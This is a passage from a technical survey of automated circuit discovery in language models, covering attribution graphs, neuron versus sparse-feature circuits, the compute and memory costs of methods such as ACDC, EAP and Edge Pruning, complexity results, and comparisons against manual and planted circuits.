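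The interpreted circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes. Some features detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause and help carry the number information to the end of the clause. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, so the model seems to handle both constructions in much the same way. However, the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

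### Attribution graphs

Scores for edges between SAE features are only local estimates, because the edges pass through the model's non-linear MLP blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024.

They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

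ŷₗ = Σ Wₖₗ aₖ, summed over layers k ≤ l,

where aₖ contains the feature activations at layer k and Wₖₗ contains the directions in which those features write at layer l. This shortens the graph when a model strengthens the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph would hide this if the model itself works that way.

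A model that runs entirely on these features is a rough copy. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the model built from it predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact copy:

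1. Replace each MLP block with the transcoder features.
2. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run.

On that prompt, the copy's output is identical to the original model's. The only remaining non-linear step is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, so every direct effect on a feature's input is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

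aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input. For example, edges of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 give an input of 1.4, and a feature with a threshold of 1 would then have an activation of 1.4.

The graph contains the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. About 100 features are active at each token position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

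N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output receives an edge of 3 from feature F and one of −1 from feature G, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. F receives equal input from the token "Dallas" and an error node, and G receives all its input from the token "capital".

| Node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.75 |
| Feature G | 0.25 |
| "Dallas" | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
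| Error node | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| "capital" | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

In another example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote the full acronym. To test these paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time in the original model. The features further along that word's path became weaker, as the graph predicted. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues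 (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a library for finding such feature circuits, which people can also use through the website Neuronpedia.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. In the example above, 37.5% of the influence on the output comes from an unexplained source. With the largest transcoders, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malicious code. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

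Sparse feature circuits allow edges into error nodes, so researchers can at least see which features affect an error. In the Matryoshka experiments, Arora and colleagues instead gave each SAE error its own score but let the error vary only between two fixed values, so it did not respond to changes in earlier nodes.

Frozen attention hides a different part of the computation. The graph shows what information a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attends to that token. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku connects the first "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally", but does not show how a head located "Sally" as the word that followed the first "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945, but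 did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. An attribution graph would also miss the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

The interventions on features cannot fill this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in those experiments too.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know that the declining features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

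An exact match on one prompt does not prove that the copy and the model use the same mechanism. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the experimenters made the same small change in the copy and the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The changes diverged further in later layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

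The Anthropic researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is their own judgement, not a measured success rate, and the case studies they highlight are among the successes.

### Neurons before the down-projection

Neurons did worse than sparse features in the first comparison, but Arora and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work had used the wrong neurons. An MLP block first computes a large set of hidden activations, applying a non-linear function to each one separately. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes them into the block's output. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of this output as neurons, rather than the hidden activations.

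Suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it contributes (1, −1, 1, 1) to the output. A circuit of hidden neurons needs one node to preserve this contribution, but a circuit of output coordinates needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates.

Arora and colleagues repeated the four agreement tasks on that model, using 300 prompt pairs per task to find the circuits and 40 to test them. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed this gap, and about 200 hidden neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP improved circuits of MLP-output features only slightly and did not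 improve circuits of residual-stream features.

Hidden neurons also did well when the search used only clean prompts, with zeros in place of the corrupted activations. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusions.

The figure of 200 covers only the MLP part of the computation. The attention heads stay intact during the test, so the circuit does not explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. The circuit is also less sparse in its connections than in its nodes. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per prompt, and needed about 100,000 of these edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

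The fixed sentence templates may also have helped. Li and Subramani found that the neurons that recur across prompts make up only a small part of each prompt's circuit. Both results can hold if a few recurring neurons are enough for a task, but neuron circuits may generalise less well to varied text.

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits are interpretable by reproducing one of the Anthropic team's case studies in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically written descriptions of each neuron to pick 23 and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched the ones found with transcoders in Claude.

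Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These tests show that the 23 selected neurons affect the answer in the expected way. They provide much less evidence about the other 234 neurons, since the researchers chose the 23 partly for their clear descriptions.

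### Choosing between features and neurons

The best evidence for learned features is that people find them easier to understand. Marks and colleagues showed machine learning researchers the texts on which each unit was most active, then asked them to rate the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
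| Top 30 for a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The last row comes from a circuit that Marks and colleagues later edited to make the classifier depend less on gender. The neurons in this study were again output coordinates, so the ratings do not show whether features are clearer than hidden neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's raw neurons, after setting weakly active neurons to zero, and the transcoders scored substantially better on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that the most direct comparison would instead apply the same gradient-based tracing to all the neurons. Without that experiment, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the transcoders.

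Neurons are the model's own units, so unlike sparse features, they introduce no reconstruction error and need no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. Researchers can reuse a trained transcoder for any number of prompts, but tracking how circuits develop during a model's training would take additional computation.

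A feature circuit also depends on the dictionary, the set of features that the auxiliary network happened to learn. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so the same mechanism can appear as one node in a small dictionary and as several in a large one. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of how simple the mechanism is. A specific feature can also take over part of a general feature's role. For instance, a feature for American cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles because other features cover them.

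Researchers usually deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which adds another subjective choice. Neuron circuits also need grouping. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete one still has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily. They recommend comparing any new dictionary method with hidden MLP neurons to see whether learning features is worthwhile.

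## Computational cost on large models

The resources a circuit search needs depend mainly on how many times it runs the model and how much it has to store. Exact patching and ACDC run the model once per edge, so the compute they need grows with the size of the graph as well as the size of the model. For gradient methods and learned masks, the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges, but some of these methods need far more memory.

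### From edges to forward passes

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. With separate query, key and value inputs for every head, layer l has 1 + 33l nodes upstream of it. The formula used earlier for GPT-2 small then gives the following total.

| Receiving node | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 heads × 3 inputs × 16,400 | 1,574,400 |
| MLP blocks | 33 × 528 | 17,424 |
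| Output | 1 + 1,024 + 32 | 1,057 |
| All | | 1,592,881 |

Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.59 million edges, 49 times GPT-2 small's 32,491, if each attention head is counted as having its own key and value inputs. The model shares each key and value among four heads, so counting one input for each shared key and value would roughly halve the total. Using the larger count, patching every edge on 100 prompt pairs takes about 159 million forward passes, compared with 3.2 million for GPT-2 small. Each pass also takes about 65 times as much computation, in proportion to the number of parameters, so the whole search takes roughly 3,200 times as much.

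Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 97 minutes to patch all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B individually on their slowest task, or about 5.7 seconds per head. At that speed, testing every edge would take about 105 days. With exact patching, the tests could run on many machines at once because each is independent. ACDC is harder to parallelize because each test depends on which edges it has already deleted.

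The next table compares the methods on one prompt pair in Llama-3.1-8B, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching or ACDC | 1 forward per edge | 1,592,881 |
| Exact patching of heads | 1 forward per head | 1,024 |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | 5 forward and 5 backward for each of 65 stages | about 975 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | 6 forward and 5 backward | 16 |
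| EAP | 2 forward and 1 backward | 4 |

With m steps, EAP-IG-inputs takes the equivalent of 3m + 1 forward passes, so its cost is nearly proportional to m.

Even EAP computes a dot product for every edge. In Llama-3.1-8B, each dot product takes 4,096 multiplications per token, and scoring all the edges takes 6.5 billion. A forward pass takes about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly one for each parameter. Scoring the edges therefore adds almost as much arithmetic as another forward pass, which is still negligible compared with a million passes.

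The compute needed to learn a mask is proportional to the number of training steps multiplied by the number of prompts in each step. On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained Edge Pruning for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts. If each prompt takes the equivalent of five forward passes (one clean, one corrupted, one masked and a backward pass counted as two), the total is 480,000 forward passes. ACDC needs 6.5 million for 200 prompts, more than 13 times as many. However, ACDC took only seven times as long in their measurements, probably because a pass with masked edges is slower than an ordinary one.

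### Memory

EAP has to store the difference between each node's clean and corrupted outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 node outputs, each with 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 100-token prompt needs about 0.87 GB, and a batch of 32 such prompts needs about 28 GB, on top of 16 GB for the model's weights.

The gradients take up even more space because there are 3,105 node inputs. Storing all of them for the same batch would take about 81 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. A program can avoid this by multiplying each gradient by the stored differences as soon as the backward pass produces it, then discarding the gradient. Smaller batches also help. The backward pass also needs memory for intermediate results from the forward pass, but gradient checkpointing can reduce this by discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed.

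Edge masks create a larger problem, because each input becomes a separate mixture of earlier outputs. Llama-3.1-8B normally has 65 different input states per token, one for each attention layer, each MLP block and the output. Edge masks raise this to 3,105, and training has to compute them all and either store or recompute them for the backward pass.

The effect is already visible on GPT-2 small. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reports that Edge Pruning used 33 GB of memory on an Nvidia H20, compared with about 6 GB for ACDC.

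### Measured times on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI, using one H100 for each run.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's speed advantage over EAP on the largest dataset is misleading because EAP doesn't need that much data. Edge Pruning always ran for 3,000 steps, so it went through the small datasets hundreds of times and the largest only once. EAP read every prompt, but its circuits were slightly less faithful with 100,000 prompts than with 200, which took 21 seconds.

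Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the number of Edge Pruning steps mattered much more than the size of the dataset. With 200 prompts, the KL divergence fell from 3.56 after 400 steps to 0.46 after 1,600 and 0.23 after 3,000. With 100,000 prompts, it was 4.17, 0.39 and 0.19 at the same step counts. Stopping early would save time but make the circuit much worse. The full 3,000 steps took about three and a half hours on their H20.

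### Combining attribution with pruning

Using a fast method to discard the least promising edges first can shorten training. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) rank all the edges with EAP, remove those with very low scores, and run Edge Pruning on the rest. They set the EAP threshold low to keep edges with small individual effects.

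They tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small with one H100. All the circuits left out about 94% of the edges.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 0.698 | 3.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.772 | 3.48 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 seconds | 0.759 | 3.42 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost little accuracy. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP lost when Gu and colleagues used it alone to find a small circuit. But the first stage can permanently remove an important edge if the edge's gradient score is close to zero, as happens with saturation. Gu and colleagues had not tuned the threshold that controls this risk, and they tested it on only one task in one small model, so whether it would work elsewhere is unknown.

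### Mixed precision for ACDC

PAHQ (per-attention-head quantization) keeps ACDC's edge-by-edge search but reduces the memory and time each test needs by storing numbers with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 32 throughout the model does not work, because ACDC has to detect small changes in large sums. The 8-bit format that Wang, Yang and colleagues used has only three bits for the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only whole numbers, so 8 + 0.4 rounds back to 8 and the effect of the patch disappears.

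PAHQ therefore keeps full precision only where the current test needs it:

1. Store a low-precision copy of the model on the GPU and the 32-bit weights in the computer's main memory.
2. For each edge, load the 32-bit weights of the head that the edge leaves.
3. Compute that head in 32 bits and the other heads in 8 bits. Components other than heads use 16 bits.
4. Carry out the low-precision computation while the 32-bit weights are loading, so the transfer adds little time.

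Step 4 accounts for most of the gain. Without overlapping the work, a search took 94 minutes, and with it 20 minutes.

| IOI in GPT-2 small, one H20 | Time | Memory | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 99 minutes | 6.23 GB | 0.92 |
| ACDC with 8 bits throughout | 28 minutes | 4.15 GB | 0.27 |
| ACDC with PAHQ | 21 minutes | 4.24 GB | 0.85 |

PAHQ cut search time by 79% and memory use by 32%, but the circuits it found were somewhat less faithful. Faithfulness fell by a similar or smaller amount on the docstring and Greater-Than tasks. The faithfulness scores come from searches with a higher threshold than the timed searches.

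Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on GPT-2 medium, large and XL, where plain ACDC was too slow to use as a comparison. PAHQ's circuits had a KL divergence between 0.85 and 0.93, far below EAP's 3.20 to 3.92. But PAHQ's circuits are still poor, since all of them did worse than the value of about 0.69 expected from random choice.

A fivefold speedup is also small compared with the increase in computation from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. It would shorten the estimated 105 days to three weeks. PAHQ would help EAP much less, because EAP scores many edges in one backward pass and would need high precision for all of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive search by intervention remains an open problem for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

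### Searches on billion-parameter models

Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) showed that an edge-level search is possible on a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, but takes a lot of compute. Each run used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, and 600 GB of system memory. They split the model's weights across the GPUs, used 16-bit precision and gradient checkpointing, and trained for 6,000 steps with a batch size of 1. The prompts were short, with at most 72 tokens.

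The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with three worked examples. They then tested both circuits on both kinds of prompt, replacing every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
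|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit nearly matched the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it, with less than 0.04% of the edges. The shared edges also did clearly better than guessing between true and false, so the model probably uses some of the same machinery for both kinds of prompt. Despite their similar accuracy, the circuits did not always give the same answers as the full model, agreeing with it on 90% and 91.25% of the prompts of their own kind. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small part of the result by hand, because even a circuit of about a thousand edges is hard to interpret.

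Searches over whole heads take far less compute. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner trained in 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching of every head took 97 minutes. JuntaLearner was four to seven times faster than exact patching in every timed run on this model. But it was two to eight times slower on GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, where exact patching took only seconds to minutes.

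Exact patching needs one pass per head for every prompt pair, while JuntaLearner has a fixed training budget. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Qwen3-1.7B has 448, too few for JuntaLearner to save computation. Exact patching is therefore still the simplest choice for ranking heads in a small model. JuntaLearner should become more competitive as the number of heads grows, provided that larger models do not need many more training steps. Arora and colleagues also used 5,000 training steps for Matryoshka in their additional tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, whether the units were neurons or sparse features.

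Sparse features require a trained dictionary before the search starts. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 3,844 H100-hours for training the larger Gemma 2 transcoder, which is enough compute for more than three Edge Pruning runs on CodeLlama-13B. This training is unnecessary if someone has already released a suitable dictionary. Arora and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B.

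The size of the model also says little without the type of circuit and the test that researchers applied to it.

| Model | What researchers searched for | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | Edges | Ablated everything outside the circuit |
| Pythia-12B | Important single nodes | Patched the nodes individually |
| Gemma 2 9B | MLP neurons | Ablated neurons inside or outside the circuit |
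| Llama-3.1-8B | Edges, heads, neurons and features | Ablated components inside or outside the circuit |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not published | Sparse features for single prompts | Changed selected features with attention frozen |

Bhaskar and colleagues also cite earlier circuit analysis of how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. That analysis did not use an automated search over edges.

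### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The work needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network, a more basic difficulty that faster chips and better code do not remove. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this growth in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They proved their results for networks made only of multilayer perceptrons, with individual neurons as the units.

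One version of the circuit discovery problem is to take a network M, an input x and a number u, and find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but finding one is hard because there are so many candidates. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose just 10 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Versions that require the circuit to match the network on every possible input are even harder, since just checking a proposed circuit may take an impractical number of runs.

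Adolfi and colleagues also examined two common ways around NP-hardness. The first is to find an algorithm whose running time grows rapidly only with a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. An algorithm whose time doubles with every layer could still be fast on shallow networks. For many of the problems, however, keeping the network shallow does not make the search easy. The second is to accept a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, or an answer that is correct with high probability. They ruled out several such guarantees for many of the problems.

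An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. If neurons are ablated one at a time in any fixed order, some ablation must break the behaviour, because the full network produces it and the fully ablated network does not. The circuit just before that ablation is quasi-minimal. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the circuit may include unnecessary neurons and may still contain most of the network.

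These theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show that finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is hard. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, such as a few heads with large effects. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is still informative, citing experiments in which existing methods returned unfaithful or conflicting circuits. That evidence is indirect, because a poor gradient estimate or an unsuitable corrupted prompt could cause the same failures.

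The results limit what a fast method can guarantee. EAP, ACDC and learned masks run in practical time because they do not guarantee the smallest faithful circuit. If one of these methods finds a small circuit, then a circuit of that size exists, but failure to find a smaller one is weak evidence that none exists.

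## Agreement with manual circuits, exact patching and planted circuits

A fast search cannot guarantee that it has found the right circuit, so researchers compare its results with manually found circuits, exact activation patching, and circuits deliberately built into a model. All of these references have errors or gaps, so a disagreement does not always mean the search method is wrong.

### Recovery as classification of edges

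Conmy and colleagues treated the recovery of a manual circuit as a classification problem, in which the search predicts whether each edge in the model belongs to that circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the manual circuit's edges that the search keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps.

Suppose a graph has six edges, two of them in the reference circuit, and a method ranks those two first and third.

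| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate gives a curve, and the area under it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.875. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-reference edge, as it does in seven of the eight possible pairs here. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. ACDC does not rank edges, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and made a pessimistic assumption about the curve between the resulting points.

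The area under the ROC curve gives little weight to small circuits. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the manual Greater-Than circuit has 262 edges, which leaves about 32,200 others in GPT-2 small. A false-positive rate of 1% means about 322 wrong edges, more than the reference circuit contains. But the range from 0 to 1% is a hundredth of the curve's width, so a method can have a large area even if its small circuits consist mostly of wrong edges.

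### ACDC and EAP against manual circuits

The table gives the areas for the methods that Conmy and colleagues compared. ACDC and subnetwork probing used KL divergence. The HISP figures are for the task metric, because KL divergence has no useful gradient at the clean run.

| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
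| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

ACDC came first on all three tasks, but its lead over the next method was at most 0.05.

ACDC's best-known result is a single circuit for Greater-Than. It has 68 edges, all of them in the manual circuit, and covers all five of the manual circuit's component types. The false-positive rate was therefore 0, but the true-positive rate was only 26% (68 of 262 edges). Conmy and colleagues obtained this circuit with the task metric, for which ACDC's area under the ROC curve on Greater-Than was only 0.46. One threshold can give a small circuit with no wrong edges even if the larger circuits at other thresholds contain many.

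Syed and colleagues then compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks, running ACDC with both KL divergence and the task metric. EAP had the largest area on two tasks and the highest average, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the third. With only three tasks and imperfect references, these results are modest evidence that EAP is more accurate, but much better evidence that it can recover manual circuits about as well as ACDC with far less computation.

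### How inaccurate scores can still recover a circuit

The docstring model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, so Syed and colleagues used it to check EAP's estimates. The agreement was weak. A straight-line fit accounted for 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27) and had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope alone does not show that EAP generally overestimates effects. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 means that the EAP scores and the exact effects had almost the same spread. A correlation this weak would produce a slope near one half even without a general overestimate.

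For some edges, however, EAP does overestimate the effect. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the highest EAP score and moved its activation gradually from the clean to the corrupted value. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then less steeply, so the gradient at the clean value predicted too large a change. They found the same pattern for the other outlying edges.

Accurate estimates therefore cannot explain EAP's success. EAP more likely succeeds because recovery depends only on the order of the scores. If EAP gives a circuit edge with a true effect of 0.4 a score of 0.9, the error does no harm as long as irrelevant edges score lower. The IOI scores fit this explanation, since only six edges outside the manual circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

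ACDC's search method may also have helped EAP in the comparison. An early mistake affects ACDC's later tests, whereas EAP scores all the edges before removing any. Still, EAP's approximation made its IOI circuits less faithful than those from exact patching in Hanna and colleagues' experiments.

Running ACDC on the subgraph that EAP selected improved recovery on the docstring task. ACDC can only remove edges, so some of EAP's errors must have been irrelevant edges with high scores. But the combination had two thresholds to vary instead of one, which gave it more chances to produce a good result.

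### Errors in the manual reference

People who find a circuit by hand usually describe groups of heads and the connections between the groups. The classification test requires labeling every edge as in or out of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues had to convert these descriptions into sets of edges. For IOI, they linked every head in one group to every head in any group connected to it, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

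The original analysis of Greater-Than included every connection from earlier components into the queries of the middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the connections from early MLP blocks. Any omitted connection that a search returns counts as a false positive, even though the original analysis included it.

The docstring circuit shows the problem most clearly. The original study proposed specific edges, but the researchers lacked the software to test them. Conmy and colleagues later tested those edges.

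| Circuit | Edges | Mean logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Manual circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

On its own, the manual circuit prefers the wrong answer. ACDC's area of 0.98, its best on any task, therefore measures how well it recovers a circuit that does not perform the behaviour. The 258-edge circuit does perform it and is closer to the full model, but at least 221 of its edges count as false positives. ACDC also kept head 1.0, which was missing from the main manual circuit. The researchers who found that circuit later added the head to improve the circuit's performance.

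### Circuits planted in a model

A planted circuit avoids these problems because its designers know which components should matter. Tracr's compiled programs were the first such test, and ACDC recovered two of them perfectly with zero ablation but not with corrupted inputs. But most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and no two features share a direction. *InterpBench* provides 86 small transformers that each contain a known circuit but have weights more like those of ordinary trained models. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

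They trained each Tracr-based transformer as follows.

1. Match every head and MLP block in the compiled program's circuit to a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no match.
2. Patch a matched component in both models with its value from another input. Train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Patch an unmatched component in the new model, and train the model to keep giving the correct output.
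4. Train the model to give correct outputs without any patching.

An earlier training method lacked step 3, so unmatched components could affect the output. Suppose a model should compute 3x + 2. A matched node could compute the whole answer while two unmatched nodes output x and −x. Those two outputs cancel, so the model passes steps 2 and 4, but patching either unmatched node alone changes the result. Training continued until the main models passed the patching tests in steps 2 and 3 on every validation example.

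The developers ran five discovery methods on 16 of the models and measured the area under the curve for edges. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. Edge-masking subnetwork probing was close behind and did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. ACDC's advantage over the node version of subnetwork probing was much clearer than in Conmy and colleagues' tests on manual circuits. The developers conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but finding no significant difference on 16 models does not prove that the methods perform equally well.

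Plain EAP performed poorly. The developers found very small gradients in the trained models and suggested that training to perfect accuracy may have caused them. EAP-IG, which also uses gradients away from the clean input, did not have the same problem. If this explanation is right, EAP's low rank is partly due to how the circuits were planted.

A method could fail on InterpBench's models because of their unusual gradients and still work on a language model. This weakens the developers' argument that InterpBench is a worst-case test, where failure on such simple models predicts failure on large ones. Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models, because each model in the benchmark performs only one small algorithm, so a search never has to separate the circuits of different tasks.

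Even in a model with a planted circuit, the form of ablation determines which nodes affect the output. Only the circuit's nodes had an effect when activations were replaced with their means or with values from corrupted inputs, but other nodes also had an effect under zero ablation. Step 3 allows an unmatched component to add a constant that the rest of the model relies on, and zero ablation removes that constant.

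### What each direction of exact patching misses

Exact patching can show whether a gradient estimate is accurate, but its result depends on the direction of patching. Noising, the usual direction, patches activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how far the metric falls. Denoising does the reverse and measures how far the metric rises.

Chen and colleagues use three logic gates to explain when the two directions disagree. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Suppose a gate's inputs, A and B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

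| Gate | Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses the inputs of OR gates, denoising misses the inputs of AND gates, and both find the inputs of ADDER gates. Most discovery methods use noising. Among these, greedy searches and learned masks usually keep one input of an OR gate, while EAP keeps none because the gradient of the gate's output is zero at the clean run.

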